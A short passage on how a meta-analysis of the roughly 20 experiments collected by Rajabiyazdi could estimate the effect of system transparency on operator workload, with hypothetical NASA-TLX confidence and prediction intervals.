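A meta-analysis could estimate the effect of transparency on workload more precisely than a single experiment can. At least 20 of the experiments that Rajabiyazdi collected measured workload, but the analysis so far covers only task performance. If 20 experiments with about 30 people per group showed an average change in workload of zero, with a between-study spread of 0.3 standard deviations, researchers could rule out an average increase of more than about 0.15 standard deviations, or roughly three points on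 the NASA-TLX. The prediction interval for a new system would still include an increase of about 11 points, so its designers would have to measure their own operators' workload.
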